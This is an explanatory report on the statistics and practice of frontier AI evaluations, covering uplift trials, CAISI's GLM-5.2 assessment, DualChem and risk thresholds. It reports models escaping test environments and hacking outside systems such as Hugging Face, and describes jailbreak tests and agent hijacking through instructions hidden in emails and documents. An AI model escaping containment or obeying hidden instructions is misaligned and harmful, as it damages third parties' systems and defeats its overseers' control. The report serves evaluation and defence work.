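CAISI published the formula and explained how it weighted the benchmarks, so another team with the same question-level results could repeat much of the calculation. Readers still have to check what each margin of error represents. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists a score of 91.4 ± 2.0 on GPQA-Diamond in its table of benchmark results. The 2.0 is consistent with one standard error on 198 questions, so the 95 percent margin would be about 3.9 points. The report's error bars on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software, also show one standard error. Two weeks later, UK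 AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 95 percent intervals for the same benchmark, which makes the bars about twice as long for the same uncertainty. Both captions are accurate, but using the same convention in both reports would be an easy improvement.

### Perfect scores and very small tests

The simple formula fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives GPT-5.5 a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on a benchmark of 30 mathematics problems. Taken literally, this would mean GPT-5.5 had no chance of failing a similar problem.

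*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the simple formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the mathematical basis for the formula. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 100 percent, or a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results.

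For 30 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89 to 100 percent. For 70 percent on 198 questions, it runs from 63.3 to 76.0 percent, which is almost the same as the simple interval and still includes 75 percent. The choice of formula matters most for short tests and extreme scores, and many tests of dangerous abilities are short and produce extreme scores. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, for example, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of its choice on the target. By the Wilson formula, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 8.6 percent.

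### Long tasks for agents

Long agent tasks are harder to fit into a GLMM. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed the full attack once, which gives a Wilson interval of about 2 to 40 percent for its success rate. One of the strongest earlier models succeeded seven times in ten, which gives an interval of about 40 to 89 percent.

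Even these wide intervals cover only repeated attempts at one network. They don't account for how much success would vary between networks, because a tester cannot estimate τ from a single network. The basic formula also counts only success or failure, so it ignores partial progress such as Kimi K3's, which reached step 17 of 32 on average. A developer would want to use that progress, but cannot treat the steps as 32 independent questions because each depends on earlier ones.

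The tasks in an agent benchmark also tend to share sources. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of shared sources with a small mathematics model. Scores on a test of 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the test instead used ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary interval stayed about the same width, so it contained the true score in only 51 percent of the ten-template tests.

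Whether this is a problem for ExploitBench depends on the claim. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that two different standard errors can both be correct for different targets. The 41 tasks are a reasonable sample for a claim about flaws in V8. But because they all come from V8, no calculation on their results can show how much the results would differ for other software, which a claim about software in general would require.

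Qiu suggests getting that information from other systems' results. He used public results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much scores would spread if a tester drew 40 tasks from only a few of the benchmark's 12 software projects. For samples from two, four or eight projects, the predictions were within 3 percent of the typical spread for 119 other systems, although individual systems varied considerably. Developers could do something similar with agent tasks if they and outside testers shared enough results from older models.

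### Errors outside the interval

A confidence interval covers chance variation under the tester's assumptions, but not the effect of the tester's choices, such as which benchmarks and prompts to use. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which included private ones, it was closer to a model released eight months earlier. The margin of 28 points does not account for this difference. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt its developer recommended, while the standard errors on those benchmarks were between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

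A narrow interval also does not show that a test measures the ability people are worried about. In the hypothetical case, Alder's model scored 58 percent on an exam, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. Birch's model broke into three of five practice networks, which gives a Wilson interval from about 23 to 88 percent. Alder's result is much more precise, but only Birch tested whether its model could break into a network.

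## Testing how much a model helps a person cause harm

Birch could test its model's hacking ability without involving anyone else, because the model attacked the practice networks by itself. But when a chatbot gives advice on laboratory work, a person has to carry it out, and that person may misunderstand good advice or recognize bad advice and ignore it. A developer that fears this kind of misuse therefore needs to measure uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

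Measure 2.2 calls for test participants who represent the relevant population, which here is people who want to make a weapon. Researchers can't recruit them, so they look for volunteers with a similar level of skill and have to argue that the results also apply to the relevant population.

### How an uplift study works

Most uplift studies are designed as randomized controlled trials, which medical researchers use to test drugs. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a report for the research organization RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on uplift studies. They found that the studies' results increasingly inform decisions about AI.

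Researchers choose a harmless task that requires much the same skills as the misuse they fear. They randomly give some participants access to a model, while the others have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Everyone attempts the task with the same equipment and time limit. Ideally, the judges don't know which group each participant was in. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the estimate of uplift.

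Random assignment keeps the groups similar apart from their access to the model. If participants could choose, the more skilled or determined ones might prefer the model, and the researchers would credit it with success that came from skill or determination.

Evaluators can report uplift as a difference or a ratio, which can give very different impressions. If the success rate rises from 5 to 10 percent, it increases by 5 percentage points and doubles. A rise from 50 to 55 percent is also 5 points, but it increases the rate by only a tenth. For rare and severe events, AISI suggests multiplying the harm by the increase in its probability, which requires the difference. A reader who knows both success rates can calculate either figure.

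### The 2025 laboratory trial

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. The tasks represented parts of viral rescue, the process of recovering infectious virus from genetic material. Some participants could use language models from mid-2025, and the others had ordinary internet resources. In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

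With 153 participants, those percentages correspond to 4 of the 77 people with models and 5 of the 76 with ordinary tools. If two more people with models had finished, their group's rate would have been 7.8 percent and the models would have appeared to help. A 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from the Wilson interval for each group, runs from about 10 points in favor of ordinary tools to about 7 points in favor of the models, which would roughly double the completion rate.

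Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the individual tasks and estimated that success at a typical task was 1.4 times as high with a model. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers added this analysis after the trial. It deserves less weight than the main result, because researchers who can choose among many analyses after a trial are more likely to find an apparent effect by chance.

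A 1.4-fold gain on each task could add up to a much larger gain over a whole procedure. Suppose a procedure has three tasks and a novice has an independent 40 percent chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. If a model raises each chance to 56 percent, the chance of completing all three becomes 17.6 percent, 2.7 times as high. The trial's completion rates are evidence against an 11-point rise, which is above the top of the interval, but they are compatible with a smaller one.

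The trial gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. But it could not distinguish between no effect and a doubling of a novice's chance of finishing. Whether a doubling is acceptable depends on the biological thresholds that developers set.

### How many people a trial needs

The main obstacle was that so few people finished in either group. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a certain size if that effect exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. If *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ is the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

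*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
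| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 20% | About 70 |
| 40% | 56% | About 150 |

With about 76 people in each group, Hong and colleagues had enough participants to detect a fourfold rise from 5 percent, but only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling. Raising that chance to 80 percent would have required about 860 novices in total, more than five times as many as they had, all supervised in a laboratory.

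Researchers could use an easier task instead. If 40 percent of people succeed without a model and 56 percent with one, 150 people per group are enough to detect the difference. But success at one easier task is weaker evidence that someone could complete the whole procedure.

A developer that wants to release a model usually hopes to show that it adds little to a person's ability to cause harm. A statistically insignificant result cannot show this, because a very small trial will nearly always produce one. The developer would have to state the largest increase in the success rate it would accept, then show that the whole confidence interval for the increase is below that limit. If 5 percent of people succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 300 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 5-point increase.

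### Wrong advice and practical skill

Success rates don't show why so few people finished. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. If that was the main barrier, models that give better answers would not help novices much more.

The trial's transcripts suggest that it was not the only barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND, examined the advice models gave participants in the trial, which it attributes to the group Active Site. The advice was frequently incorrect, but accuracy rose between the mid-2025 and 2026 models. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

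This makes it risky to apply the trial's result to newer models. Some participants may have failed because they followed bad instructions, and a more accurate model would remove that cause of failure. But the transcripts can't show how many would have succeeded with good instructions, because someone who orders the right DNA fragments still has to join them, keep cells alive and recognize when a step has failed.

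The reanalysis also shows why researchers should keep transcripts. A reader could not tell from the completion rates alone whether participants had received bad advice, ignored good advice or failed to carry it out. Each would have different implications for the next model.

### NIST's draft and the choices behind a trial

NIST has begun to write guidance on these studies. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISSI is seeking comments on the initial public draft of SP 2400-801, which it released on November 24, 2026. "SI" is the government's new term for AI. Comments are open until February 22, 2027, so developers do not yet have final guidance from NIST. AISI's guidance on misuse went through two public drafts without a final version.

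For two competent teams to run the same study, they would have to agree on several matters that strongly affect the result.

The result of a trial depends partly on who takes part. A novice may gain a lot from a model's explanation of a basic technique, while a trained biologist may gain more from help with an unusual problem. A trial with novices is therefore weak evidence about trained people. Participants also differ in how well they use models. Someone who asks one vague question and accepts the answer will get less help than someone who gives details, asks for alternatives and reports what went wrong. Researchers can train participants to use the model, but they then measure what a practiced user can achieve, which may be more than a typical beginner could.

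A volunteer may give up after a few failures, while an attacker could keep trying for a year or find a partner with the missing skills. A short trial could underestimate what an attacker would achieve with or without the model, so its estimate of uplift could be too high or too low.

The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. If the group has only a search engine and books, the trial measures how much the new model helps compared with having no language model, but if the group can use an older model, the trial measures how much the new one adds to what is already available. AISI's approach to marginal risk favors the comparison with existing models, but over time this can hide a large total increase in how much models help people cause harm.

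Researchers also have to stop the comparison group from secretly using models, which is difficult when search engines and other everyday software include them. Suppose a model would raise the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, but a fifth of the comparison group uses it against the rules. The comparison group's success rate becomes 6 percent, and the apparent uplift falls from 5 percentage points to 4. The trial would then need about 720 people per group instead of 430 to have the same statistical power.

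The choice of task determines which skills the trial covers. A trial in which people write a plan is much cheaper than one in which they carry it out, but experts may give a high grade to a plan that would fail in practice. Paskov and colleagues list standardized task libraries among the solutions practitioners are developing. If different teams used the same tasks, readers could compare their results more easily and perhaps combine several small trials. The tasks would have to stay out of training data, and in biology some would be too sensitive to publish.

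Researchers should agree on the analysis before anyone sees the results. If they record completion, time taken, the number of steps finished and experts' ratings, at least one measure may favor the model by chance. They can reduce this risk by naming the main outcome in advance. They also have to decide how to count people who had access to the model but hardly used it. Keeping these people in the model group preserves the random assignment and measures the effect of access. Removing them may leave a group of unusually determined people.

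Medical researchers already have standards for much of this. SPIRIT lists what a trial's plan should contain, and CONSORT lists what the published report should contain. Uplift researchers could adopt most items with little change, such as reporting how they assigned participants and how many dropped out. They would need to add details that a drug trial doesn't have, such as the exact version of the model, its tools and safeguards, and any training participants received in using it.

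The model's version is especially important because a company may update a model during a trial. Participants who start late would then use a different product from those who started early, though under the same name. Paskov and colleagues also mention versioned evaluation infrastructure as an emerging solution. This could let researchers track what they tested and, if the developer preserved the old version, test it again.

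### DualChem, a cheaper substitute

A benchmark avoids most of these difficulties because it involves no participants. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions cover molecular design, methods of making chemicals and the handling of information, among other subjects. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them.

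DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, the project's research lead at Scale, gave the example of making a protein, where the same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Their judgments of the seriousness of a question's risks also differed considerably from the experts'. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. Sehwag had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but their refusals did not follow that pattern. These are Scale's own figures. The company hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields.

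The accuracy figures concern the models' knowledge, and the refusals concern their safeguards. An attacker who can get around safeguards could get more help from a model that knows a lot of chemistry but refuses every dangerous question than from one that answers everything but is usually wrong.

Sehwag said Scale wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. FedScoop explains uplift as assistance beyond the person's existing knowledge. That is a lower bar than a trial's comparison, because a novice can also look things up. A correct answer that appears on the first page of search results is new to the novice but adds little to what they could have done without the model. To interpret a score of 67 percent as uplift, a developer would need to know how a novice with a search engine would score on the same questions.

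Answering a question is also only part of helping someone. Experts chose the questions in DualChem, but a novice has to identify the problem, describe it accurately, recognize whether the answer makes sense, and then carry it out with real equipment. According to Smith, CAISI cautioned in its draft advice on benchmarks that automated tests are less effective when a person is involved in the task.

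A model's benchmark score could differ greatly from the success rate of a person who follows its advice. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, the model's advice on each step has a 67 percent chance of being correct, and one mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent and a novice never notices them, the chance of getting ten correct answers is 0.67¹⁰, or about 2 percent. At 95 percent accuracy per step, it would be about 60 percent. A fairly ordinary improvement on a benchmark could therefore greatly increase a novice's chance of success in the laboratory.

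The same calculation could also mislead. A novice might notice that a step had failed and ask again, which would raise the chance of success, or carry out correct advice badly, which would lower it. The model may also be least accurate on the difficult steps. A developer cannot calculate these effects from DualChem's scores and would have to observe people using the model.

DualChem is still useful for comparing models. With 600 questions, the 95 percent margin of error on a score of 67 percent is only about 4 points if the questions are a fair sample of their kind. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, although this makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions' quality. The benchmark is quick enough to repeat for each new model, and a large jump in score would be a good reason to run a trial with people.

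### New models arrive before the results

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published their results in February 2026. When Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of the trial's transcripts that November, those models were more than a year old. In mid-November, in *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol among the latest releases.

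Part of this delay is hard to avoid because researchers have to recruit people, arrange safety training and wait for cells to grow. A larger trial would produce a narrower interval but would probably take longer, so its result might be less relevant by the time it was published.

The delay matters more when a trial finds little or no uplift, because a newer model may still help novices. If the old model helped them a lot, a newer one with more accurate advice will probably help at least as much, provided its safeguards are no stronger. Developers should therefore be more cautious about relying on an old negative result than on an old positive one.

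Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping a trial running and adding new models as they appear. They would also need to keep recruiting people to the comparison group, because search engines and other ordinary tools improve. A developer could use such a trial to test a model before release, but it would have to give researchers early access and might have to postpone the release until enough participants had finished.

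A much faster option than another laboratory trial is to give a new model the questions that participants asked in an old trial and have experts grade its answers. Unlike DualChem, this uses questions from real novices. But it cannot reproduce the rest of the conversation, because a participant who received a better first answer would have done something different in the laboratory and asked a different second question.

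## Government testing of frontier models

Researchers can run an uplift trial before a model's release only if the developer gives them early access. NIST's AI center already has early access to many American models and wrote much of the guidance on how to test them, so its evaluations are a good way to see whether anyone can follow that guidance.

### Access by agreement

AISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Later that year, AISI and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published reports on both. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

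On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. NIST said in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

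All of this testing is voluntary. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so developers decide for themselves what to change after a worrying result. NIST's announcement leaves out how long before release CAISI receives a model, which affects how much elicitation its testers can do. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

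### What the public sees

CAISI publishes only some of its results. Its reports from September 2025 to July 2026 include five on Chinese models, in which American models appear mainly for comparison. This is probably because the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and because CAISI can download open models without an agreement.

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order, number 14409, set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers and the companies that build benchmarks. CAISI published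 reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, so the pause either ended quickly or did not cover all reports.

However, the reports now cover less. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) found that the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department in August about press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such results. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on these talking points, although the Action Plan had called for this kind of test.

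Khanna also complained about the center's leadership. The White House removed Collin Burns after four days in charge in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

### CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is a useful test case because it describes its methods in unusual detail. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model on June 16, 2026. CAISI must have edited the report after its July 8 cover date, because the text gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17.

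CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. Every model scored at least 95 percent on the three mathematics benchmarks. The table shows five of the other six. Scores are percentages, with margins of one standard error.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
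|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: write attacks on browser software | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | None given |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench: rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix real bugs | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
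| FrontierScience: answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 73.5 ± 3.1 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. It put GLM-5.2's hacking ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

The results also let CAISI check the claim by GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8. The standard error of that difference is √(4.5² + 4.0²), or about 6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But PortBench covers only one kind of programming, and Z.ai may have had other kinds in mind.

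CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open model at its release. The uncertainty is justified because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were too close to separate on software engineering alone. GLM-5.2 looked stronger on hacking, which CAISI counted as part of coding, but DeepSeek's only hacking score in the table is an estimate from part of the test.

### Settings and budgets

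CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. It used a version of the model with lower numerical precision because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check for mistakes in the setup, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

For agent tasks, CAISI used a standard harness and limited the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. The weighted total is:

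output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so its total input can be far larger than its unique input. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 1 million unique tokens, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million. Its weighted total is 930,000 (300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000), just under the higher limit.

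A fixed budget is better for comparing models than for finding the most each can do, and CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and token limits. UK AISI and CAISI allowed up to 100 million tokens when they tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. CAISI's agent scores are therefore best read as somewhat conservative estimates of the most a model can do.

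CAISI also varied the safeguards by type of test. For the capability tests, it turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are separate filters around a model. It left the model-level safeguards on, which are the refusals a model learns in training. For the security and safeguard tests, it used the American models as they are available to the public. Running both kinds of test largely solves the problem with Measure 2.3's call for deployment conditions.

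Anyone with a copy of an open model can train away its refusals. CAISI did not test such a version of GLM-5.2, so it may have underestimated what the model could do for an attacker. This omission probably had little effect on the ExploitBench results, because GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten tasks that CAISI checked.

### Safeguards and hijacking

CAISI tested whether models would refuse 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It also tried 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the jailbreak, yet it cooperated fully on the ten ExploitBench tasks, where the instructions did not sound malicious. A developer that ran only the refusal test could have concluded that the safeguards worked well.

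In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI measured whether models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident but useless answer could therefore score as high as a dangerous one. The report also has no benchmark of dangerous biological abilities and no test with human participants, so it cannot show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

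CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker misuses an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the agent will read. The tests combined four harmful tasks with these three routes. For each combination, CAISI used a development set to choose the best of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success on separate test cases. Choosing and scoring an attack on the same cases would inflate its score. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Attacks tailored to each model were more effective, but CAISI tried them with only one task and one route.

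### The evaluation compared with Measure

CAISI's report does not mention the AI RMF, but its contents can be compared with the framework. As with GPT-4's system card, a match does not mean that anyone followed the framework.

| Subcategory | What CAISI reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1: choose methods for the main risks | A description of each benchmark | The attackers and types of misuse that each benchmark represents |
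| Measure 1.3: use independent assessors | Tests by a body that did not build the model | An outside review of CAISI's own choices |
| Measure 2.1: document tests and tools | Metrics, settings, budgets and harnesses | Private questions, results for each task and transcripts |
| Measure 2.3: test in conditions like deployment | Safeguard tests on public configurations | Z.ai's own online service, which may have extra filters |
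| Measure 2.6: compare risk with tolerance | Nothing | A tolerance and an estimate of harm |
| Measure 2.13: evaluate the metrics | A check against Z.ai's scores and a note on low SWE-bench results | Evidence that the benchmarks predict real attacks |

CAISI is strongest on documentation. Another team could download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public benchmarks with nearly the same settings, but not PortBench, the hijacking tests or the private safeguard tests. The gap under Measure 2.6 is understandable because developers set their own risk tolerance and CAISI was an outside tester.

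Even on a public benchmark, the same model can score differently from one test to the next. In late July, UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4 percent in CAISI's earlier report. If both runs were equally precise, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. The testers may also have changed the settings, but their joint assessment gives too little detail about the ExploitBench runs to tell.

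The choice of benchmarks needs outside review because these comparisons have political uses, and a tester who wanted a particular winner could choose benchmarks that favored it. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The evaluation did have real findings. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

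For its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. The GLM-5.2 report has no similar statement, and for that evaluation CAISI added ExploitBench and dropped a test of abstract reasoning. There may be good reasons for both changes, but publishing the list of benchmarks before testing would let outsiders confirm that the results had not influenced it.

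### Tests on data that developers cannot see

CAISI's private benchmarks, like Scale AI's DualChem, are hard for outsiders to check. Jake Taylor, who set up the center at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for public, standardized tests, because AI capabilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, by contrast, told FedScoop that governments need tests the models have never seen.

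NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program (AITE), which began in July 2026, is a compromise in which NIST keeps the test data private but publishes each model's scores. A different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, runs the program.

Participants provide either data or a model. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a useful task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. Both must accept a participation agreement, and the model must work with NIST's software interface.

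NIST tests models in the order it receives them, as capacity allows. According to the program's road map (NIST, 2026), the public leaderboard will list each model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty. NIST treats the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not secret.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a program whose first three tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The public safety task uses video. The program started with results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases and eventually wants it to cover hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields.

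None of the first tasks measures severe misuse. Skill at interpreting genomic images may overlap slightly with skills useful for biological weapons, but it cannot show that a model could help someone make such a weapon. AITE also tests models without human users, so it does not measure uplift. NIST's *FAQs* warn that models may perform quite differently on new data and tasks. Three datasets provide very little basis for estimating how much performance would vary.

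NIST could add misuse tests later, but the current design is poorly suited to them. Attackers could use a public ranking of how well models help with weapons to choose one. Even the finished program would not handle classified data, which some of the most realistic tests might require. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expected a bad result could decline to submit its model.

### When models reach real systems

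AITE protects test data from developers, but testing can also put outside computers at risk. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outside systems during testing, as Taylor notes. The OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Khanna cites security researchers who reported that Kimi K3 had also left a test environment and reached the open internet in August.

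These incidents showed a limit on how realistic a test can safely be. A model performs best when it has tools, time and network access, but these also make it harder to contain, as does turning off its safeguards.

Testers can use an isolated network instead, but the test is less realistic. The simulated network in the Kimi K3 evaluation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, and its designers deliberately built in a route for an attack. UK AISI and CAISI therefore claimed only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it initial access. That is a careful interpretation of one success in ten attempts, but the test did not show how the model would do against a well-defended company.

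Measure 2.2 calls for protecting people who take part in a test, but a model being tested can break into the computers of a company that has not agreed to take part. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such incidents, including assessing the risks before a test and verifying containment before restarting. The agencies also recommend independent external auditors, according to the National Law Review (2026).

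## Deciding which result is too dangerous

CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2 could write attacks on browser software but did not decide what score would be too high. Under the AI RMF, the developer makes that decision by comparing the result with its own risk tolerance. In practice, the developer needs a threshold, set in advance, above which it will add safeguards or stop.

In comments to the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2024, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI objected that the first draft of the misuse guidance used "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" interchangeably. They proposed separate names for limits that people often confuse. The examples in the table are invented, except for the number of operations.

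| Type of limit | What it is based on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | A release may add at most ten expected deaths a year |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do, and whether its safeguards are adequate | A model that can take over a practice network needs filters and customer checks |
| Red line | What the model can do, whatever its safeguards | The company will never release a model that can design a new pandemic virus |
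| Training compute threshold | The computing power used in training | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations gets extra tests |

### A hypothetical risk calculation

Suppose Birch, the developer from the earlier example, fears that its next model could help someone release a dangerous pathogen. Birch adopts the risk threshold in the table, ten expected deaths a year. To estimate the risk, it multiplies together the number of attempts a year, the amount the model adds to each attempt's chance of success, and the number of deaths in a successful attack. All the figures here are invented.

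| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year by people using the model | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Increase in the chance of success | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deaths in a successful attack | 100 | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| Added deaths a year | 0.001 | 3 | 10,000 |

The highest total is ten million times the lowest, but that range overstates the uncertainty because Birch is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about everything. If each range is a 90 percent interval, the errors are independent, and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the combined interval spans √(2² + 2² + 3²), or about 4.1, factors of ten. It runs from about 0.03 to 360 deaths a year, and the limit of ten is well within it.

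Birch also has to choose which number to compare with the limit. The middle estimate is 3 deaths, which is acceptable, but a few terrible possibilities raise the average to about 200, which is not. An expected number of deaths is an average, so Birch should use 200. However, that figure depends heavily on the guesses Birch knows least about. If Birch lowered the highest death toll in its estimate to 10,000, the average would fall to about 19. If it also lowered the highest number of attempts to one, the average would be about 3 and Birch could release the model. Testing the model would not help Birch decide whether to make those changes.

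More testing would not help much. Even if a perfect uplift trial showed that the model added exactly 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, the interval would still run from 0.05 to 200 deaths a year, because the remaining uncertainty is about attackers and pathogens.

A capability threshold is easier to apply. Birch could decide to add safeguards to any model that raises volunteers' success rate on a harmless substitute task by more than 5 percentage points. If the model made no difference, an uplift trial with about 300 people per group could rule out an increase that large.

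### The argument over risk thresholds

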